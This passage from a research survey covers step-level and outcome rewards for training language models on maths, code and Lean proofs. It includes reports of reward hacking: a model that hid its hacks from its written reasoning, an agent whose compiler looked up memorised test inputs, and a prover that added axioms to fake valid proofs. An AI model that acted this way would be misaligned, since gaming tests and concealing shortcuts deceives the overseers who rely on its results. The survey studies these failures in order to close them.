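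The researchers' own method kept the outcome reward and added a correct worked solution to each group. In a group with five failed rollouts and one correct solution, the mean reward is 1/6. After GRPO's usual scaling, the correct solution has an advantage of about 2.2 and each failure about −0.45. Accuracy on the linear-algebra task rose to 99.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 65.7% for the largest and 60.6% for the smallest. Starting with easier problems also helped two of the three models. The models lacked successful examples, and giving finer credit to failed attempts didn't make up for that.

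### Step rewards on top of outcome rewards

Step feedback has a better record when the policy already succeeds some of the time. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single reward for a whole solution rewards wrong steps or penalises correct ones. They judged each step in 1,000 maths solutions sampled from an 8-billion-parameter model. Half of the 388 solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of all steps in those solutions were wrong. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct.

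The second figure is less serious than it looks, because uniform credit can still be correct on average. Wrong steps in successful solutions are a bigger problem if the goal is a valid argument, because checking only the answer does not detect them.

The SRaR method uses a *rubric*, a checklist written for each problem. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics by comparing successful and failed solutions. An item can describe a good move, a pitfall, or a bonus for something like an independent check. A judge model identifies which items apply and to which step. SRaR adds up each step's points, normalises them against the same-numbered step in the other rollouts, and adds the result to the usual outcome advantage.

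If three of four rollouts of the odd-number proof are correct and one has the faulty S2, the scaled outcome advantage is 0.58 for each correct proof and −1.73 for the faulty one. If the rubric gives 0.8 points for expanding the square correctly and −1 for the slip, the normalised scores for S2 are also 0.58 and −1.73. Adding the two gives the faulty S2 a total of −3.46, double the penalty from the outcome alone. S1 and S3 in the same proof are correct, but they still get −1.73 if no rubric item applies to them.

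Matching steps by number is also fragile. If one solution begins with an extra line, its third step corresponds to the second step in the others.

Across six maths tests, SRaR beat its strongest baseline by an average of 3.57 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. That baseline gives one rubric score to the whole response. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%, while the share with repeated rewriting and rechecking fell from 48.1% to 26.5%. SRaR was also best on three of four code-generation tests. Because the baseline used rubrics too, rubrics alone probably don't explain the gains, and attaching the points to particular steps seems to have helped.

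Process rewards also helped in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which trained agents to analyse data. The model scored 78.73% on one test and 64.84% on another, higher than a model trained with outcome rewards alone. In the outcome-only run, the policy's entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 steps and the reward stopped rising. With process rewards, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising, which suggests that the policy was still exploring.

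### Step rewards that help early and harm later

Zhao and colleagues found that the timing of step-level feedback matters. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to edit film trailers, a task far from proofs but with long sequences of interdependent decisions. The outcome reward was a score for the finished edit. In two of the runs, a language model also judged every turn, and training added this process reward to the outcome advantage with a weight of 0.5. One run kept the weight fixed, while the other reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. *Fine Cut*, the longest of the four kinds of task, involved sound and transitions.

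| Training | Average score, all tasks | Score on Fine Cut | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3 |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1 |
| Process reward, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2 |

With a fixed weight on the process reward, the agent learned to inspect the footage and reason at length, which the judge scored highly, but it often ran out of time before delivering an edit. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Cheng and colleagues' maths policies showed the same pattern when they began to write "Thank you" instead of solutions. Removing the process reward partway through training preserved the early gains and avoided most of the damage.

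The benefit was concentrated in Fine Cut. On the three shorter tasks, outcome rewards alone averaged 0.559, close to the reduced-weight run's 0.568. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because Fine Cut attempts mix good and bad turns more evenly, and the more mixed an attempt is, the less a single score indicates about any one turn. On their measure, where 0 means that all the turns with a clear verdict are of one kind and 1 means an even split, Fine Cut scored 0.65 and the other tasks between 0.30 and 0.39.

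About half of the steps in Xie and colleagues' failed maths solutions were correct, so these solutions look more like Fine Cut than like the shorter tasks. This is only a weak reason to expect step rewards to help with long proofs, because the Fine Cut result rests on 26 test tasks scored by a judge model, and the researchers chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong.

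### When training changes only what the model admits

Step rewards usually depend on what the model writes, and the model can change its wording without changing its method. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google analysed the run to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning.

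Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning, presumably from the grader, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

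The same thing could happen with a process reward for mathematics. Suppose a policy writes, "I can't prove that k(k + 1) is even, so I'll assume it," and the judge penalizes this sentence. The penalty is meant to teach the policy to prove the missing fact. But it may be easier for the policy to learn to leave out the admission and state the fact as obvious, which earns the same reward as a proof if the judge doesn't notice the gap.

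A strict judge can treat a missing justification in a finished proof as an error, because the model is supposed to deliver a complete written argument. Private reasoning does not have to be complete, and developers may want to read it to learn what the model is doing. An outcome check that never looks at this reasoning gives the model no direct incentive to disguise it, but it also rewards any shortcut that passes. Many of the maths experiments reward steps in a single text that serves as both reasoning and solution, so the rewards influence both.

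## Programs: feedback from running the code

The result is easier to separate from the reasoning in a program than in a maths solution. A developer can delete everything the model wrote before the code, run the code and see whether it works. A program has *executable correctness* if running it on every permitted input gives the result the task requires. This is a property of the whole program rather than of individual lines.

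### An off-by-one error

This Python function should return the largest number in a list:

```
def largest(a):
    best = a[0]
    for i in range(1, len(a) - 1):
        if a[i] > best:
            best = a[i]
    return best
```

Every line reads well, but the loop never reaches the last item because `range` leaves out its upper limit, len(a) − 1. That limit looks natural because it is the last item's position. The function fails only when the largest number comes last. It passes tests on [7, 2, 5], [3, 8, 1] and [4], but for [2, 5, 9] it returns 5 instead of 9.

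Whether the loop line is correct depends on the rest of the program. The same line would be correct in a function that counts the items larger than both of their neighbours, because the first and last items have only one neighbour. Even in `largest`, a later line could fix the error by comparing `best` with the last item after the loop.

| Feedback | What it would report about `largest` |
|---|---|
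| Sentence-level preference score, treating each line as a sentence | Perhaps a high total, because the code is tidy, with a share for every line |
| Line-level score from a process reward model | A low score for the loop line if the model notices the limit, otherwise high scores throughout |
| Unit test on [2, 5, 9] | Fail: expected 9, got 5 |
| Execution trace on [2, 5, 9] | `best` is 2; with i = 1, `best` becomes 5; the loop ends; the function returns 5 |

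If the preference score beats the group's average, S2T-RLHF makes the loop line more likely along with the rest of the program. The line-level judge scores the loop line before the program is finished, when a later line could still add the missing comparison. The unit test shows that the program is wrong but not where the mistake is. Every value in the trace follows correctly from the code, so the trace locates the mistake only for a reader who knows that i should also have taken the value 2.

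### From test results to rewards

Suppose we run a program on K tests, and let sₖ be 1 if it passes test k and 0 otherwise. Its pass fraction is r = (s₁ + … + s_K)/K. An *all-or-nothing* reward is 1 if r = 1 and 0 otherwise, while a *pass-fraction* reward is r itself. `largest` passes three of its four tests, so its all-or-nothing reward is 0 and its pass-fraction reward is 0.75.

A compiler or interpreter can add more grades. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind TIPS, tests a scheme modelled on StepCoder, an earlier method. A program gets 1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing a test, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. `largest` would get −0.3, and the earlier summing loop, which reads past the end of its list, would get −0.6.

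Partial credit is attractive because an all-or-nothing reward gives the model nothing to learn from when every program in a group fails. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rewards in otherwise identical training runs. The runs used GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that compares each program with the average of the others in its group. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

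| Model and algorithm | All-or-nothing, 1 attempt | Pass fraction, 1 attempt | All-or-nothing, 16 attempts | Pass fraction, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit sped up early learning in the first of these runs but gave no lasting gain, and it lowered success over 16 attempts by about two points in every run. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did switching to the all-or-nothing reward after a third of the training.

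The fraction of tests a program passes is a poor measure of how close it is to being correct. In one task, the program must replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One attempt multiplied the whole grid into an enormous number and divided it by each entry in turn, passing 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another attempt used a better approach but passed fewer tests because of a logical slip. Partial credit therefore rewards a program with an unworkable approach more than one that needs only a small fix.

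Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in 392 tasks where no sampled program passed every test. In 57.4% of them, at least one program with an unproductive approach had a positive advantage while a nearly correct one had a negative advantage. The figure is approximate because a language model sorted the programs into these categories, but it is the most direct evidence that adding up passed tests can mislead training much as adding up valid steps can.

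### Finding the faulty line by running the program

Error messages usually include a line number, so a training method can penalize that line. But the line number shows where the program crashed, which may not be where the mistake is. For example, a loop that sums an array can crash when it reads `a[i]` because the loop condition on the line above is wrong.

Another source of detail is *coverage*, a record of which lines ran during a test. StepCoder uses only the lines that ran in the update, since the others can't have caused the failure. For `largest` on [2, 5, 9], this excludes nothing, because every line runs.

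Comparing traces goes further. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, assume that each training problem comes with a correct reference program. For a program that runs but fails a test, their method works as follows:

1. Run both programs on the first failing input and record the variables at matching points.
2. Find the earliest point where the values differ. A language model helps to match this point to a stretch of the code.
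3. Give the whole advantage to the tokens in that stretch and none to the others.

Suppose the reference is `largest` with `range(1, len(a))`. In both programs, `best` is 5 after the first pass. The reference then starts another pass with i = 2, while the faulty program leaves the loop. If the localiser assigns that difference to the loop line, that line gets all the blame, which is very close to the ideal.

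With a 6.7-billion-parameter model, this method solved 82.1% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. GRPO solved 79.0% and StepCoder's masking 78.7%. On MBPP, another set of short problems, the three scored 68.9%, 67.4% and 67.0%. The lead over GRPO on HumanEval is only about five problems, which is weak evidence. The ablations are more persuasive. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers applied the advantage to random stretches or to later differences, so the location seems to matter.

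The reference program is also the method's main weakness. A program that sorts the list and returns the last item is correct, but it has no variable to compare with `best`. The method also extracts rules from the reference, such as which data structures a solution may use, and a program that breaks one gets a reward of 0 even if it passes every test. Kumar and colleagues say that correct programs seldom failed their structural check. Longer programs can be designed in many ways, so correct ones would probably fail it more often.

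### Predicting what a program will do

Intermediate values are much easier to check when the program is fixed in advance. In *code generation*, the model writes a program, and the tests check it. In *output prediction*, the model reads a finished program and predicts what it returns for a given input without running it. For `largest` and [2, 5, 9], the model should predict 5 because that is what the program returns, even though a correct version would return 9. The S2T-RLHF paper's phrase "code execution" could describe either task.

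*ReMind* (2025) reports that models often mispredicted how their own correct programs would run, and the weakest scored 55.3% at this on HumanEval. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), the best setup correctly predicted 93.0% of final outputs for short inputs and 77.0% for longer ones, but it was right less than 66% of the time about values partway through a run. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls it "superficial execution" when a model gets the output right but the intermediate values wrong.

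A model asked what `largest` returns for [3, 8, 1] can answer 8 from the function's name alone. A reward for the final output can't distinguish this guess from careful tracing of the code. Only an input such as [2, 5, 9], for which the function doesn't return the largest number, exposes the guess.

*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the Math-Shepherd group) also rewards correct predictions of intermediate values. A language model first adds print statements, called *execution anchors*, after important assignments, after loops and before the function returns. At each anchor, the policy reasons in writing and then predicts what the program would print. A Python interpreter supplies the true values, so nobody has to label them. The reward rᵢ is 1 if the prediction at anchor i is right and 0 if it is wrong.

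Training compares each rᵢ with the other rollouts' results at the same anchor, as GRPO does for whole responses. It then adds 0.3 times a bonus:

rᵢ × (1 + the average of all later r's).

If a rollout's four anchors are right, right, wrong and right, the bonuses are 1.67, 1.5, 0 and 1. A correct value earns a larger bonus when later values are also correct, on the theory that it helped the policy get them. The formula doesn't check whether the later values depend on the earlier one.

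The table shows results on output prediction in CRUXEval, a test made up of short Python functions. All the models have 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Intermediate values correct (%) | Final outputs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, no further training | 51.2 | 75.2 |
| CodeReasoner, rewarded for final outputs | 63.5 | 85.6 |
| Practice on worked traces, then rewards for final outputs | 66.3 | 84.5 |
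| StepCodeReasoner | 80.7 | 91.6 |

CodeReasoner's two scores are 22 points apart, so many of its correct outputs must have come with faulty tracing. The model in the next row is a fairer baseline for StepCodeReasoner because it had also been trained to write traces. Rewarding each anchor raised intermediate accuracy by 14 points and final accuracy by 7 over that baseline. In the paper's ablation, however, the same baseline has a final accuracy of 88.0%, which would halve the 7-point gain.

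Without anchors, StepCodeReasoner scored 84.8% on CRUXEval and 77.0% on LiveCodeBench, slightly below CodeReasoner's 86.0% and 77.7%. With anchors, it scored 91.1% and 86.5%, so much of the improvement seems to come from writing out the trace at test time. On three tests of code generation, it beat the model it started from by only 1.2 to 1.7 points. Overall, the results are good evidence that step rewards help with prediction, where each intermediate value has one right answer, but weak evidence that they help with writing programs.

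Anchors also miss some of what a program does. Wang and colleagues don't allow them inside loops, because the traces would become too long. In `largest`, an anchor after the loop would show that `best` is 5, but not that the loop had skipped an item.

### Rewarding the reasoning before the code

ReCode, a method by Fan and colleagues, rewards the reasoning a model writes before the program. For each problem, a language model produces a line of reasoning, an improved version, and a version with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a logical gap. A reward model is trained on pairs of these versions with the Bradley-Terry loss. It gives the reasoning as a whole a single score between 0 and 1, so the model gets feedback on its process but not on each step.

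The reasoning score counts only if the program passes every test. Apart from a small reward for using the right format, the total is

outcome + outcome × reasoning score,

where the outcome is 1 or 0. A program that passes after reasoning scored at 0.6 gets 1.6, and one that fails gets 0 however good the reasoning was. This also helps when every program in a group passes. The outcomes are then all equal and GRPO alone learns nothing, but the reasoning scores can still differ.

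Averaged over several code-generation tests, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.4% before training, 54.9% after GRPO with test results alone and 58.5% with ReCode. ReCode's gain depended on counting the reasoning score only when a program passed every test. Adding the reasoning score to the outcome without this condition pushed the score to nearly 1 within 50 training steps, while the programs stopped improving. Scaling the score by the fraction of tests passed also did worse than requiring a full pass.

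The reward model behind these gains picked the better reasoning in only 62.6% of 219 human-checked pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A weak preference signal can evidently be useful as long as it only ranks programs that already work. But ReCode can't help with `largest`, because that function doesn't work. Its plan, to compare every item with the best so far, is sound but would get no reward.

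Researchers who want true step-level scores for code have few models to choose from, partly because of missing licences. In September 2026, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues looked for a reward model that could score half-written functions and had released weights, a declared licence and evidence that it worked on function completion (*Keep the Lineages Alive*, 2026). They found none. They identified two step-level models, CodePRM and SWE-Shepherd, but neither had a declared licence, and SWE-Shepherd scores an agent's actions in a code repository rather than half-written functions. A general language model can also act as the judge, as it did for step-wise rubric rewards.

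Ahmadi and colleagues point out that running the code is no substitute here, because tests need a complete program. Scoring the first three lines of `largest` would require the policy to finish the function, perhaps several times, and the result would be a noisy estimate of the prefix value.

### What passing the tests leaves out

Without the test on [2, 5, 9], `largest` would pass every test. Recent audits have measured how often real programs pass because their tests miss an error. Most of these audits use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model writes a *patch*, a change to the existing code, which counts as correct if it passes the project developers' own tests.

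In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened these tests by adding tests for relevant lines that the old ones never ran, and by generating plausible but wrong patches and writing tests to catch them. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, the stronger ones rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. One problem required a patch to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the necessary conversion passed. Checking which lines the test ran would not have revealed this gap, because the faulty line did run. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar case in a plotting library, where the test for missing data covered only inputs with both coordinates missing.

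Tests can also be too strict. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to look for tests that require details the task never mentions. The models flagged 23% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. In one flagged problem, a date field crashed when a user entered an enormous year. The test accepted only fixes that returned the exact text "0-0-0", which the problem description never mentions. When Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests, 61% of 2,186 patches that had previously failed now passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, since 29% of the failed patches for unflagged problems also passed when the model was forced to loosen their tests.

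OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found both overly strict and weak tests in SWE-bench Pro, and estimates that about 30% of its problems are broken. SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark, but training problems collected in the same way presumably have the same faults. During training, overly strict tests would penalise correct programs, and weak tests would repeatedly reward wrong ones.

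A program can also satisfy the tests without doing the task. Four `if` statements that return the expected answers would pass all four tests of `largest`. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found this on a larger scale by asking agents to build 30 systems, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked individual features, and the hidden tests combined them. One agent, asked for a compiler, wrote a 2,900-line program that looked up memorised test inputs. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but their systems often failed the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points for systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

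The SpecBench paper calls this difference a reward hacking gap, but that name is probably too harsh for much of it. As *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues, passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't proof of cheating. An agent may have made an honest attempt but built parts that don't work together. The distinction between cheating and honest failure matters less for training, because the visible tests reward both equally.

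Some qualities of code don't show up in any test. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches. METR adjusted this estimate for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had adopted. Some of the rejected AI patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after a review.

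A reader can often spot wordiness or a misleading variable name in a single line, and people's preferences are a reasonable way to measure these faults. A line-level preference score could therefore be useful for code if it is used only to rank programs that already work.

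## Proofs: feedback from proof checkers and proof graders

A test suite tries a program on a few inputs, but a proof has to cover every case. If the proof is in a formal language, a machine can check that it does. Most research on this uses Lean, a *proof assistant*, meaning a programming language for writing exact mathematical statements and their proofs, with a checker that accepts a proof only if every inference is valid.

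### What Lean checks

This is one way to write the odd-number proof in Lean:

```
theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  have h2 : n ^ 2 - 1 = 4 * (k * (k + 1)) := by rw [hk]; ring
  have h3 : 2 ∣ k * (k + 1) := (Int.even_mul_succ_self k).two_dvd
  rw [h2]
  omega
```

The first line is the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd integer n. The lines after it are *tactics*, commands that change the *goal*, Lean's term for what is left to prove. `obtain` introduces k, as S1 did. The two `have` lines prove S2 and S3 as separate facts. `rw` replaces n² − 1 in the goal with 4k(k + 1), and `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple whole-number arithmetic, finishes the proof. The proof is complete when no goals are left.

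Lean runs each tactic and records the goals before and after it, along with any errors. Together, the tactics build a fully explicit proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that proof against the theorem. If a bug in the `omega` tactic produced an invalid proof, the kernel would reject it.

In the faulty version, `h2` is the claim that n² − 1 = 4k² + 2k. Lean can't verify this and logs an error. It normally then assumes the claim and continues, so `h3` and `rw` pass, and `omega` fails because 8 doesn't always divide 4k² + 2k. The log therefore distinguishes S3 from S4, much as the dependency graph did, but nobody has to draw a graph.

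A tactic that raises no error is *sound*, meaning that Lean's rules allow it, but it may not help. For example, a proof could establish that 2 + 2 = 4 and never use it. A sound tactic can also make an attempt impossible to finish. Any number divisible by 16 is divisible by 8, so if the goal is to show that 8 divides n² − 1, Lean accepts a tactic that changes the goal to showing that 16 does. But the new goal is false, because n² − 1 is 8 when n = 3, and 16 doesn't divide 8. No continuation can then finish the proof, so the prefix value has dropped to 0 without an error.

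### Turning the error log into rewards

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* uses this log as process supervision, with no human labels, learned reward model or extra rollouts. The method has five steps:

1. **Parse.** Split each proof into tactics and sort them by where they start in the text.
2. **Check.** Run Lean for up to 15 seconds, and record whether it accepts the proof and which tactics have errors.
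3. **Score.** Give every tactic in an accepted proof 1. In a rejected proof, give −0.05 to each tactic before the first error and −0.1 to every tactic from the first error onward, in line with the first-error rule.
4. **Subtract a baseline.** Subtract the fraction of the group's proofs that Lean accepted.
5. **Assign.** Add the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic.

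The experiments used groups of four attempts, but a group of eight makes a clearer example. If Lean accepts two of the eight proofs, the baseline is 0.25, and the GRPO advantage is 1.73 for each accepted proof and −0.58 for each rejected one.

| Tactic | Score | Score minus baseline | Total at the tactic's first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an accepted proof | 1 | 0.75 | 2.48 |
| In a rejected proof, before the first error | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
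| In a rejected proof, from the first error onward | −0.1 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

Sound and faulty tactics in rejected proofs differ by only 0.05, and training makes both less likely. The net effect on sound tactics is smaller because they also occur in accepted proofs. A tactic that opens all eight attempts gets 0.75 in the two accepted proofs and −0.30 in the six rejected ones, an average of about −0.04. A tactic with an error never occurs in an accepted proof, so it averages −0.35. Most of the separation between good and bad tactics therefore comes from comparing accepted proofs with rejected ones, which an outcome reward already does.

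The log matters more when Lean rejects all eight proofs, because the GRPO advantages are then all 0. The tactics still get −0.05 or −0.1, so the policy learns only what to avoid.

The credit goes to the first token because that is usually the tactic's name, such as `rw` or `omega`, and the choice of tactic largely determines what happens next. In the experiments, this worked better than spreading the credit over the whole tactic or putting it on the last token. It is less suited to mistakes like the one in the faulty odd-number proof, where the choice of tactic is fine but the formula is wrong. The formula gets only the GRPO advantage.

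The paper also describes a failure on a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad about a function f with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all integers a and b. The trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, which can't reason about an unknown function. Only `omega` got the larger penalty, although the whole approach was unproductive.

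The researchers present these scores as a rough version of their ideal signal, which stays positive until the first error, without claiming any guarantee. The tactic that moves the goal from 8 to 16 doesn't fit that ideal, because it raises no error but leaves the prefix value at 0.

### How much the tactic scores helped

The researchers trained two provers with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 formal statements and tested them on MiniF2F, a set of mostly competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. The table gives the percentage of problems that one of the provers, STP-Lean, solved in at least one of 64 attempts.

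| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 |
| Both, without the first-error rule | 58.2 | 18.3 |
| Both, with −0.1 for every tactic in a rejected proof | 58.7 | 18.1 |

Using both signals added 2.5 points on MiniF2F, about twice the gain from the outcome reward alone. The ProofNet score was flat at this budget, but with 32 attempts per problem it rose from 17.2% to 18.6%, compared with 17.4% for outcome rewards. For the second prover, a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, using both signals beat outcome rewards by 0.4 points on MiniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet. These differences are small. On MiniF2F's 244 test problems, the 1.3 points STP-Lean gained from using both signals instead of outcome rewards alone amount to about three problems.

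In the last row of the table, every tactic in a rejected proof gets the same penalty, so the reward carries no information about where the error is. Yet the MiniF2F score falls by only half a point, and with 32 attempts it is slightly higher than with two different penalties (57.7% against 57.1%). Much of the gain on MiniF2F may therefore come from putting extra weight on the tactics' first tokens. On ProofNet, separate penalties do better by about a point at both budgets.

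The first-error rule seems to help, which is surprising because it discards the distinction between S3 and S4. Without the rule, S3 would keep its −0.05. The researchers argue that everything after an error depends on an invalid step. That isn't true of S3, but a clean log entry is weaker evidence after an error. In the faulty proof, `rw` passes only because Lean assumes the false `h2`. Neither labelling is accurate, and their results again differ by only two or three problems on MiniF2F.

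### Finer rewards that did worse

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, had less luck with detailed rewards. They trained another prover with 7 billion parameters, a small version of Kimina-Prover. With a plain reward for success or failure, its score on MiniF2F rose from 63.1% to 68.4% with 32 attempts per problem. They then tried adding one of three bonuses to the reward for a successful proof:

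- *Tactic count*, based on the number of tactics, scored 69.2%.
- *Automation level*, which favours powerful tactics such as `ring`, scored 68.0%.
- *State change*, which measures how far a tactic reduces the number of open goals, scored 67.2%.

Two of the three rewards did slightly worse than a reward based only on success or failure, and the third led to about two more solved problems. It is also unclear whether the third favours shorter or longer proofs. The paper describes shorter proofs as more elegant, but the printed formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour longer ones.

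State change shows how hard it is to measure progress in a proof. If g goals are open before a tactic and g′ after it, the tactic scores max(0, 1 − g′/g). In the odd-number proof, introducing k and rewriting the goal both score 0, because one goal is open before and after each step. `omega` closes that goal and scores 1. A tactic that splits a proof into two cases also scores 0 because it adds a goal, even though the proof may need the split.

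None of this directly tests credit for individual tactics. The bonuses applied only to successful proofs and became part of one reward for the whole proof, so they couldn't help locate an error.

Lean's error messages were more useful as input to the model. In Leanabell-Prover-V2, the model writes a proof, reads Lean's response and tries again if the proof failed. With the same rewards and algorithm, reinforcement learning reached 68.4% with this feedback and 65.5% without it. Most of the benefit seems to come from the second try, because the model's first proofs alone scored 64.7%. For a stronger starting model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the feedback raised the score by one percentage point.

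### What the leading provers train on

By 2026, provers were still usually trained with a reward based on whether Lean accepted the finished proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) calls this binary signal typical. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), a system from ByteDance, gives its prover a reward of 1 if Lean verifies the proof and −1 otherwise. Over more than 1,000 training steps, the prover's success rate on its training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while its average attempt shrank from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000. The full system solved 88% of PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

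These systems get finer feedback mainly by dividing the work into *lemmas*, smaller statements that each have their own proof. Seed-Prover 1.5 submits one lemma at a time to Lean and saves those that pass. If S2 and S3 were separate lemmas, a mistake in S2 would leave the proof of S3 intact. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a related training method in which the prover gets a pass or fail for each subgoal, and counts this as denser supervision. An important advantage of a lemma over a tactic is that it has its own statement, so Lean can establish that the lemma is true, not only that the step was allowed.

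Some of the best results come from general-purpose models that use Lean but have no special training as provers. *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, January 2026) announced such a system, built on Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) also solved all 12 problems from that contest. On a new set of IMO-style problems, it raised the success rate of general-purpose models from under 10% in one attempt to 70%, compared with 48% for a specialised IMO system. LEAP divides each problem into smaller parts and revises them in response to Lean's output. By August 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, with about 18 lemmas per proof and an average cost of $74.

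A pass-or-fail reward from Lean has therefore been enough to train strong provers, and detailed feedback has helped mostly while a model is working on a problem. Tactic-level rewards might still help, but nobody seems to have tested them at this scale.

### Slow proofs and fake proofs

Training runs limit how long Lean can spend checking each proof and usually treat a timeout as a failure, so valid proofs can go unrewarded. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) rechecked 870 proofs that had timed out, allowing ten minutes each. Lean finished checking 797, of which 463 (58%) were valid. A model trained to predict whether Lean would accept a proof accepted about 80% of the valid ones, so a learned verifier can recover some of the lost rewards, at the risk of also accepting invalid proofs.

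The time limit can also distort step-level rewards. In the tactic-score experiments, a proof that timed out got 0 for every tactic, which is higher than the −0.05 for a sound tactic in a proof that Lean rejected. A policy could in principle gain a little by writing proofs too slow to check.

Fake proofs did more damage in the training of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan. Around step 80, the share of proofs that passed rose sharply. The training pipeline checked that the file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit the rest of the file. For example, it could add its own axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A file that declares "8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n" as an axiom can then prove the same statement as a theorem in one line.

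The team wrote a stricter check that compares the structure of the proof file with the original statement, then resumed training from step 80. The table shows how many of 1,024 proofs passed each successive check.

| Check | Model trained with the loophole | Model trained after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Target theorem is also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
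| Strict structural check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The first model looked far better by the old standard but produced just over half as many valid proofs as the second. The kernel worked correctly, but some of the proofs it accepted were of something other than the intended theorem in the intended setting. Developers have to close such loopholes before models learn to exploit them during training.

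### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematics is not written in Lean. The ProcessBench annotations showed that a solution can reach the right answer through a flawed argument, and a theorem has no final answer to compare.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid ones when checking proofs. To train a grader, they collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof, had a model write solutions, and had mathematicians score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.

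The grader, a language model, writes an analysis that lists any problems and ends with a score. If the expert's score is s and the grader's is s′, the reward is 1 − |s′ − s|. Like TIPS, the grader learns from verdicts on whole proofs, without step labels.

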